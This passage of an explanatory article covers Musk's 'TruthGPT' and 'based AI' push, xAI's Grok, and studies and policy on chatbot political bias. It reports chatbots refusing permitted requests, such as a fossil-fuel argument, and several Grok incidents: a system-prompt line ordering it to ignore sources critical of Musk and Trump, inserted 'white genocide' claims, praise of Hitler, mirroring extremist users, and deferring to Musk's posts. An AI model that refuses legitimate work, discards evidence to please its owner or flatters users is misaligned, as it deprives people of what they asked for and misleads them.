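# "Based AI" and "TruthGPT": Elon Musk's call for an uncensored, anti-woke chatbot

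## What Musk asked for in 2022 and 2023

"Based AI" and "TruthGPT" were Elon Musk's names in early 2023 for the kind of chatbot he wanted as an alternative to ChatGPT. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he bought the social network Twitter, now X, in October 2022. He believed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training it to give politically acceptable answers at the expense of true ones. He said an AI that sought the truth would be more honest and less likely to harm humanity. He founded xAI in March 2023 to build one, and the company released a chatbot called Grok that November. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since changed its name.

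### The complaints about ChatGPT

Musk liked ChatGPT at first. On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released it, he called it "scary good" and warned that "dangerously strong AI" was not far away (Fortune, 2022). He also complained that the news media were ignoring it because "ChatGPT is not a far left cause" (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, Fortune, 2023). His tone had changed by 16 December, when he tweeted in reply to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Prakash, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*, 2023).

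"Woke" comes from African American English, where it meant alert to racial injustice. It spread widely from 2014 with the Black Lives Matter movement, and by the end of that decade, according to Merriam-Webster, some people were using it as an insult for anyone who seemed left-leaning. Musk used it in this critical sense to describe progressive views on race, gender and social justice. One writer in The American Mind (2023), a conservative outlet, thought that early ChatGPT did lean left but that "woke" had become "too subjective to be illuminating".

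Musk was reacting to a run of screenshots from users who gave ChatGPT paired requests and posted the results when it treated the two differently. In January 2023, National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke* asked for a story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020. ChatGPT declined, saying that this had not happened, but readily wrote a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, which had not happened either. The article objected to the double standard without defending every idea used in the tests.

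In the best-known pair, ChatGPT would not write a poem about Trump's positive attributes but wrote one about Biden's. The tweet showing this drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Musk replied, "It is a serious concern." A few days later he wrote "Concerning" under a thread about ChatGPT's refusal to use a racial slur in a hypothetical scenario. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) describes a version in which saying the slur would have averted a nuclear apocalypse.

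In December 2022, according to The College Fix, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument "for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". ChatGPT replied that promoting fossil fuels went "against my programming", and added a few lines on climate change. Musk said of refusals of this kind, "There is great danger in training an AI to lie". Altman responded to such complaints by saying that much of what people took for censorship was an attempt to stop ChatGPT "from making up random facts".

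Musk also had an older quarrel with OpenAI. He co-founded it as a non-profit in 2015 and co-chaired its board, then left the board in 2018. OpenAI attributed his exit to a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work; Musk later added that he had disagreed with some of the team's plans. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. By February 2023 Musk was calling it, in a post that TheBlaze quotes, a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman, testifying in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, attributed the attacks to "jealousy" on the part of a man who was starting a competitor. Rivalry may well have sharpened Musk's complaints, but the screenshots he shared were real.

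### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Whether anyone had trained ChatGPT "to lie" depends on how OpenAI shapes its answers. The company explained this in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023 in response to the criticism. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and picks up facts, grammar and some of the text's biases. During fine-tuning, human reviewers follow written guidelines to rate the model's answers to sample requests, and further training pushes it towards the kind of answer they rated highly. The guidelines cannot cover every request, so the model generalises from the examples, and a reviewer who marks down abusive answers may end up teaching it to avoid a whole subject.

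A developer can change a chatbot's behavior more quickly by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, because this requires no retraining. In February 2025, a change of instructions was enough to make xAI's Grok briefly block results saying that Musk and Trump "spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

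A refusal can come from a deliberate rule, from reviewers' tastes, or from a bad generalisation that nobody intended. There is little evidence for Domingos's claim that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" ChatGPT towards left-wing ideology. People at OpenAI told Semafor that they had made no rule against discussing Trump and could not fully explain the refusal. One guess was that reviewers had marked down inflammatory text, much of which concerns Trump on the internet. These insiders were defending their own product, but the fossil-fuel case also suggests that OpenAI did not intend the refusals. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) summarises OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers, which gave "an argument for using more fossil fuels" as an example of something ChatGPT *could* provide. ChatGPT listed ten benefits of fossil fuels when Fox News made a similar request in December, but later refused.

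None of this shows that ChatGPT was unbiased. OpenAI conceded that many complaints about bias and offensive output were valid and that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered. It called any political bias that emerged from the process "bugs, not features". Such problems could last for months. Researchers writing for Brookings reproduced the Trump refusal in mid-April 2023 and found it gone in early May.

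### From TruthGPT to Grok

The day after OpenAI published its explanation, Musk tweeted, "What we need is TruthGPT". Two days later, on 19 February, he tweeted "BasedAI" in praise of the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. He was replying to the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had written that Bing's chatbot sounded "more fun, engaging, real and human" than ChatGPT, which Greenwald called a "liberal scold". An Associated Press reporter had challenged Bing's chatbot about its mistakes. Hetzner (2023), in *‘Based AI’*, recounts that it denied having made any, accused the reporter of spreading falsehoods, compared them to Hitler and Pol Pot, and commented on their face, teeth and height.

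Merriam-Webster's *based* defines the slang term as "unconcerned with what others think". The entry traces it to the Californian rapper Lil B, who took an insult related to "basehead", a cocaine user, and turned it into praise for being yourself. The alt-right picked it up online in the 2010s. Daniel (2023), in *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’*, instead explained it as a conservative counter to "woke" that derives from the phrase "based in fact", which would make a based AI factual by definition. The Spectator's *What is ‘based’ based on?* (2025) gives the same history as Merriam-Webster and rejects the "based in fact" derivation: "It is short for no such thing." Bing's chatbot was based in the dictionary's sense, but by the AP's account it was wrong about its own errors, which makes it an odd model for a TruthGPT.

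By then Musk was already recruiting. On 27 February The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had approached researchers about a new laboratory to compete with OpenAI, and that he wanted Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left Google's DeepMind, to lead it. The site read Musk's comments as implying a chatbot with fewer restrictions on divisive subjects. Babuschkin told the site that this was not the objective. The goal, as Prakash quotes him, was "to improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness of these language models". The Decoder's *Elon Musk reportedly wants to develop his own ChatGPT* adds that he had not yet signed a contract, so he was describing a plan. On 28 February Musk posted a meme in which a monster labelled "based AI" scares off one labelled "woke AI".

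Musk incorporated X.AI Corp in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of new AI systems. Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) records that some commentators found this ironic. The two acts are compatible, since someone who wants everyone to stop may still prepare for the likelier case that nobody does. But a pause would also have given Musk, who knew he was starting late, time to catch up.

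He said as much to Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, in an interview that aired on 17 April. Carlson suggested that the world needed a third option besides OpenAI with Microsoft and Google with DeepMind. Musk agreed to try to create one, though he said he was "starting very late in the game". TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* has the fullest quotations. Musk worried that OpenAI's chatbot was learning to be politically correct, which he called "simply another way of saying untruthful things". He said that training an AI to be deceptive was a sure path to "AI dystopia". His alternative was TruthGPT, "a maximum truth seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He said this might be "the best path to safety" because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe". He drew a comparison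 with chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but choose not to (Bateman, 2023). He also called for a government agency to regulate AI.

When Musk presented the company on 12 July 2023, it was called xAI, not TruthGPT. Its website gave its goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe", according to Space Daily's *Musk launches xAI to rival OpenAI, Google* (2023). Musk now said that curiosity would make its AI safe, whereas other developers tried to program in morality. Two days later, he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz's *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (2023).

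Grok followed in November. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", advised people who hate humour to stay away, and said that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". As advertising, this is hard to reconcile with Babuschkin's account of the aim. The technical part of the announcement is closer to his account. There, xAI called reliable reasoning its most important research direction, said it wanted tools useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views", and admitted that Grok "can still generate false or contradictory information". xAI also reported that Grok's model scored 73.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. That was slightly above the 70.0% of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, but well below the 86.4% of the newer GPT-4 from OpenAI, the company Musk accused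 of training AI to lie.

### Three claims, and one question to test them on

A serious version of Musk's argument, which he never set out at length, starts with fine-tuning, which rewards the answers that raters approve of. If raters mark down true statements because they offend, the model learns to produce answers that win approval instead of true ones. Such a chatbot could mislead nearly everyone, not just one newspaper's readers, if people come to use it in place of Google and Wikipedia, a fear Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation expressed in Guynn's report. Telling people what they want to hear also becomes more dangerous as the system grows more capable, because its makers depend on its answers to know what it is doing.

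One of the three claims in that argument is that rival chatbots are politically slanted and therefore untruthful. Studies can measure the slant, but a slanted chatbot is not necessarily untruthful. A poem praising Biden is neither true nor false, and refusing to write a similar one about Trump is unfair but not a lie. Musk gave Carlson no detailed examples of untruth. Perhaps the closest he had was the fossil-fuel refusal, in which ChatGPT cited a prohibition that was not in OpenAI's guidelines.

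Another claim is that Musk's company could build a chatbot that tells the truth. Only Grok's performance can settle that. The last claim is that a truth-seeking AI would be safe. Here "truth-seeking" describes the AI's goal, whereas in the complaints about ChatGPT "truth" described the accuracy of its answers and, often, their politics. A chatbot could give accurate answers without having the goal of understanding the universe.

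If a chatbot declines to answer "Should the world burn more fossil fuels?" and its developer retrains it until it answers, the only change is that it refuses less. If it answers no and the developer rewards the opposite answer until it says yes, its politics have changed, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because the answer depends partly on how to weigh cheap energy today against a warmer climate later. Its accuracy depends on the facts it cites, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes or how many people lack electricity, and it could get these right or wrong with either answer. Greater accuracy may even require more refusals, if Altman was right that some of them stopped ChatGPT from making things up. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* later found that Grok would discuss the dangers of climate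 change but would also bring in people who cherry-pick data to play them down.

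## Whether chatbots lean left

Musk's complaint that rival chatbots lean left became government policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order's leading example was a failure at Google that supported the complaint much better than ChatGPT's poems had.

### The Gemini images and the executive order

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, Gemini, began generating images of people. Users soon found that it varied race and sex even when the result was historically inaccurate. When asked for German soldiers of 1943, it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew female popes, non-white Vikings and non-white American Founding Fathers. Some users posted examples of it refusing to draw white people. Musk wrote on X that the episode exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

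Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people. Its users are all over the world, and those who ask for a picture of football players probably want that range. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said, plausibly, that Google had not wanted inaccurate historical images. But his account supports much of Musk's complaint, because Google itself traced the false pictures to a social aim it had trained into the product, while OpenAI's staff could not trace ChatGPT's Trump refusal to any rule.

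The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies may buy. The first is "truth-seeking", a term Musk also uses, but the order applies it only to the accuracy of answers and does not mention an AI's goals. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second condition, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this condition partly through disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing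 the system.

Of the order's three examples of the problem, only the Gemini images are clearly about accuracy. In another, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, which is unequal treatment. In the third, a model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a strange moral judgment rather than a factual error. Trump was less careful with the distinction at the signing, where he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

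In practice, the order has mostly led to documentation requirements. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the two conditions to their purchasing rules. At a minimum, vendors must provide an acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts or the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance sets no score that models must reach, exempts national security systems and expires after two years.

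Departments then wrote their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made a contract clause mandatory from May, but exempted contracts with the outside organisations that manage and operate its sites, because the rules were hard to apply to research. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, met more resistance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the agency's draft, and that the objections were partly about the "unbiased AI principles". The agency made some of the changes that industry wanted, and its rule took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon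 had issued its own guidance by 23 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to fit their models to the government's definitions of truth and neutrality. The definition of "truth-seeking" is hard to object to as written, but the risk depends on who applies it. An administration that treats a moral judgment as an inaccuracy might do the same with a fact it dislikes. So far, vendors have had a lot of leeway because they can comply through disclosure and don't have to meet a passing score.

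### Objections to the word "woke"

Some critics thought the charge itself was confused. In VICE's *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’*, written when news of Musk's plans broke in 2023, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called it "a moot question asking which chatbot is more or less woke". She said the word is subjective and treats a system as a person when it is parroting the information it was trained on. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought the label also misdescribed ChatGPT's politics, which Keyes saw as a politics of automation, insecure work and centralised computing power that suited Musk well. Keyes said that declining to shout racial slurs did not make a system left-wing.

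A chatbot's answers can favour one side, and anyone can count how often they do, although Luccioni is right that the chatbot need not hold opinions as a person does. The Gemini images showed that training text is not the only possible cause of a lean. Keyes's point about who gains from the technology could be correct even if ChatGPT's answers also supported the Democrats' tax policy.

Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected to Musk's remedy. In an interview that Daniel reported, he said that if Musk answered "woke" AI with "based" AI, the result could be "a fragmented A.I. universe" like that of cable news and social media. This objection applies whether or not ChatGPT is biased. Greenblatt wanted developers to disclose their training data and how they test their products.

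### What the tests measured

Early studies gave chatbots political questionnaires made for people. The best known is by David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, who in 2024 gave 24 chat models, including Grok, 11 such tests ten times each. Nearly all came out left of centre on most of the tests. Rozado also tested five base models, which had learned from text but had not yet been fine-tuned, and they scored near the centre. This is not clear evidence that fine-tuning causes the slant, because the base models' answers were often incoherent, and incoherent answers tend to average out to the middle. Questionnaires also require a choice between fixed options, and people rarely use chatbots that way.

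In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two Stanford political scientists, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked some 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most of the models as leaning left on a majority of the questions. Respondents placed OpenAI's models furthest left and xAI's next, and rated Google's and DeepSeek's close to neutral. Because voters of both parties saw the same lean, the result is harder to explain as raters mistaking unwelcome facts for slant. Hall told the Washington Post that people also preferred neutral answers, even to answers that favoured their own party (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

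In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a test similar to the requests for Trump and Biden poems. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a pair asking for arguments for the Democrats' and the Republicans' approaches to health care. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, two Claude models in 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic was testing its own product, though two rivals scored slightly higher. On this measure, most of the leading chatbots had largely fixed the fault that prompted the 2022 and 2023 complaints.

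A month earlier, OpenAI had published a self-assessment estimating that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of bias on topics such as abortion. *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems newsletter post on research into how Americans see bias in AI models, placed both companies' studies in the context of Trump's campaign on "woke AI" and described the companies as "scrambling".

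The Washington Post got much less flattering results in June 2026 when it ran its own test, putting the Stanford and Dartmouth questions to six models. It told them to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that gave only the left-leaning side: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, taxing the wealthy more and single-payer health care, and just one of its answers gave only the right-leaning side. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only the left-leaning side half the time.

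Anthropic told Schaul that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The word limit is a weakness, since the original study used the same instructions but allowed longer answers, and a model that would have presented the other side in a second paragraph had no room to do so. The limit may inflate the numbers, but Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93% of the time, so the limit alone cannot explain why GPT-5.5 so rarely used its 30 words for the conservative argument.

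The most lopsided results came just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a research team working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) analyzed the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"). Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%) and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. Of all 1,437 answers from each model, including refusals, GPT picked Democrats 75% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 66% of the time.

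Convovo had used the API, which software developers use to access a model. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the test did not reflect what users normally see. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, independently supports the second claim. The project had 160 people in five states ask their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days of the campaign. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two recommended a candidate.

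The Princeton team did find that when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. But Altman said in 2023 that letting users personalise ChatGPT was the way to deal with disagreement over what counts as neutral. If personalisation also tilts answers towards what each user already thinks, a mild form of Greenblatt's fragmentation could develop inside a single product.

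### Why Grok came out three different ways

Within a year, then, Grok looked even-handed, left-leaning and Republican.

| Test | Task | Grok | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Help each side with the same request | Grok 4: even-handed in 96% of pairs | GPT-5: even-handed in 89% of pairs |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer a policy question in 30 words | Grok 4.3: only the left-leaning side in 40% | GPT-5.5: only the left-leaning side in 80% |
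| Convovo, October 2026 | Search the web and name one candidate | Grok 4.7: Republican in 92% of major-party picks | GPT-6.1 Sol: Democrat in 97% of major-party picks |

The Grok column is not evidence of a drift to the right, even though xAI has repeatedly adjusted Grok's politics, because each version was tested on a different task. A single model could produce all three results. If a user asks it for an essay in favour of higher taxes on the rich and then for one against, and it writes two good essays, Anthropic's test counts that as even-handed. If another user wants a short answer on whether taxes on the rich should go up, and the model answers yes, the Post's test counts that as left-leaning. If a third user asks whom to vote for in Ohio, the same model might search the web, read a conservative voter guide and name the Republican.

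Convovo's follow-up runs suggest that something like this happened in the third case. In a 30-race run without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times, and its three picks were all Democrats. According to Begeek, Parikh interprets this as a sign that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers set during training, while Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

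In a larger run, Convovo again switched off search but gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT, so a lack of information about the candidates does not fully explain its refusals. The evidence that GPT itself has a preference is fairly strong. The explanation for Grok's preference is less certain, because Grok writes its own searches and selects which results to rely on, and xAI's training affects both. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that Convovo could neither read nor remove. These may have been instructions from xAI, which could account for some of the preference.

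The sources Grok uses also depend on the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models an open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. The news outlet Grok used most was the New York Times, which is not a conservative outlet. If asked to name a single candidate, Grok may well use voter guides instead, many of which are published by advocacy groups to recommend candidates.

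OpenAI's models lean left more consistently. They scored lowest in Anthropic's comparison of Google, xAI and OpenAI models, and leaned furthest left in both the Stanford and Dartmouth ratings and the Post's test. They also chose Democrats almost every time they made a major-party pick for Convovo. Each of these studies has a different weakness, but their results point in the same direction. Musk was broadly right about the politics of ChatGPT's underlying models, at least when a question pushes them to take a side. His claim fits Google's recent text models poorly, and his own company's models also leaned left in two of the tests.

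### When slant is also falsehood

Musk, though, accused these systems of lying. Strictly speaking, lying means saying something you don't believe, and none of these studies tested whether chatbots do that. A looser version of the accusation is that political training makes chatbots say false things.

Hall told Schaul that a chatbot can simply answer a question about the speed of light, but that most political questions also involve people's values. Examples include whether the world should burn more fossil fuels and whether the state may execute murderers. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty, which Gallup has long found that most Americans support. Siding with the majority would not have made its answer any truer. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, but the evidence is disputed, so a chatbot that confidently said they deter nobody, or that they certainly save lives,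 would be claiming more than anyone knows.

One-sided answers can mislead even when every sentence is true. A voter who hears only the arguments for single-payer health care, and never that it would require large tax rises, understands the choice less well. This is probably the best argument for treating slant as a problem of honesty, and it applies to GPT-5.5's answers in the Post's test. It applies less to a one-sided essay that a user requested, as in Anthropic's pairs, because the user knows what is missing.

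The Decoder raised the opposite concern, that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding balance would "relativize" facts. This is a fair warning about science, since a chatbot that gives equal space to the view that humans are not warming the planet becomes more balanced but less accurate. But science does not settle most of the positions that GPT-5.5 endorsed, such as abolishing the electoral college, and human rights are values, even if widely shared. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, even offered an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. Readers will disagree about whether that was admirable neutrality or a moral failure, but it was not a factual error.

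The accusation that chatbots lean left can be strongest when it concerns settled facts. Gemini's pictures of 1943 were historically false, partly because of a political aim, so they are the closest match to what Musk had described. A chatbot can also withhold facts out of excessive caution, without favouring either party's policies. In October 2026 Google's AI Mode, the chatbot inside its search engine, declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google's separate Gemini app correctly answered that Biden had won, by 306 electoral votes to 232. Google called the refusal a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) points out in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company can check this explanation.

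A direct test of Musk's charge would ask each chatbot factual questions with known answers, some awkward for the left and some for the right, and compare the errors. It might ask whether nuclear power has killed fewer people per unit of energy than coal (it has, by a wide margin) and whether fraud decided the 2020 election (it did not). If ChatGPT made more mistakes on the questions awkward for the left, that would be good evidence that its politics made it less accurate. The studies described here counted opinions, arguments and endorsements, and none of them compared factual errors in this way.

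## What xAI built: Grok and Grokipedia

About a month after Grok's release, the researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, an online test of more than 60 questions that places people on two scales, from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Grok came out libertarian and slightly further left than ChatGPT. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reports that Musk promised immediate action. He said Rozado's chart "exaggerates the situation", but that xAI would "shift Grok closer to politically neutral". In a follow-up also quoted there, he doubted the test's accuracy. There was some reason for doubt, since Rozado called his own results anecdotal and found that Grok moved towards the centre when he asked it to explain its thinking, according to AIPressRoom's *My Surprisingly Unbiased Week With Elon Musk’s ‘Politically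 Biased’ Chatbot*.

Grok leaned left, even though xAI was founded to escape "woke" AI. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* explains that researchers usually attribute the lean of most chatbots to their training text and to fine-tuning that rewards "kind and fair" answers. xAI used similar text and methods. Musk also admitted in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, which means training it on their outputs, so some of Grok's politics may have come from the systems he accused of lying.

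But Musk promised neutrality, and as with the fossil-fuel question, moving an answer to the centre does not by itself make it more accurate.

### The February 2025 instruction

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Musk promised that it would favour truth over "political correctness", called it "so based", and posted an answer in which it dismissed The Information as "garbage" and recommended X for news. The reporter behind Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) got a much milder answer, which called The Information a "solid source", and after a day of testing found Grok 3 "more mainstream than not".

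That same month, Grok's system prompt briefly included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," which made Grok block criticism of the two men. Igor Babuschkin, by then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added it on their own initiative and that nobody had caught it in code review. Of the known changes to Grok, this one is probably the hardest to reconcile with truth-seeking in the sense of accuracy, because it made Grok discard sources for their conclusion, regardless of how good their evidence was.

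### What went wrong in May and July 2025

For a few hours in May 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority. Musk had made similar claims. A month earlier, Grok had fact-checked one of his posts and replied that "no trustworthy sources" supported him.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. One passage added there could surface in answers about anything. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, and that this conflicted with its design as a source of evidence-based answers. xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This was a real gain in openness, and it let outsiders read many of the later changes for themselves. A few days after the incident,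 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. It blamed the same modification and said the error was fixed, but went on claiming, falsely, that academics dispute the total.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Grok's public system prompt now included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints about these instructions. The same day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. It also identified a woman in a photograph as a "radical leftist" called Cindy Steinberg and remarked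 on her surname. The woman's name tag showed a different name, and "Cindy Steinberg" was a troll account.

Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". On 12 July xAI apologised for "horrific behavior", which it blamed on an update to code that ran before the model received a request, rather than on the model itself. It said the update had, for 16 hours, restored old instructions telling Grok to be "maximally based", to "tell it like it is", and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Other restored instructions told Grok to match the tone, context and language of the X users it was replying to, which led it to express extremist views when those users did.

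xAI's account is plausible, and it fits with Musk's, but Grok was compliant partly because xAI had told it to be. The instructions also worked against each other. A chatbot that mirrors whoever is talking to it can hardly be "based" in the dictionary's sense of not caring what others think. xAI took the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt after the Hitler posts and restored it on 15 July, so it evidently considered the old instructions the main problem.

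Grok 4 came out on 9 July, while this was happening. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on subjects like abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering. When asked about the Middle East, it wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". Grok 4 also gave its surname as MechaHitler because it had looked itself up online and found the meme. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

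This last fix was good, and it went against Musk's interest in having his views repeated. But if xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour would have been hard to predict, because Grok 4 had inferred on its own that Musk's opinions mattered since it was xAI's chatbot.

### Changing the answers Musk disliked

In September 2025 the New York Times tried to measure how the changes to Grok had affected its politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters asked Grok, through its API, 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate Grok's older behaviour, they repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. A shift between two runs therefore probably comes from the prompts, although the answers may not exactly match what users saw on X.

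One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok responded that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, it responded that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Musk's June complaint had been about Grok's reply to a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which The Decoder notes several studies support. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so the July answer doesn't strictly contradict the June one. Still, Musk had objected to a research-backed claim, and xAI responded by changing Grok's instructions.

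The other clear case involves a matter of judgment. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. No new evidence on the question had emerged overnight, so the change could have made Grok more accurate only by luck.

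Across the whole set of questions, the changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). TelecomLive's *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image* reproduces the Times's statement that the shifts appeared "in some cases" to reflect Musk's priorities. That hedge seems right. A system prompt gives only imprecise control, and an owner with full control of Grok's politics would not have moved a third of its answers to the left. But the Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. On these questions, the public Grok's extra slant came mostly from the instructions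 xAI had added.

### Independence and accuracy

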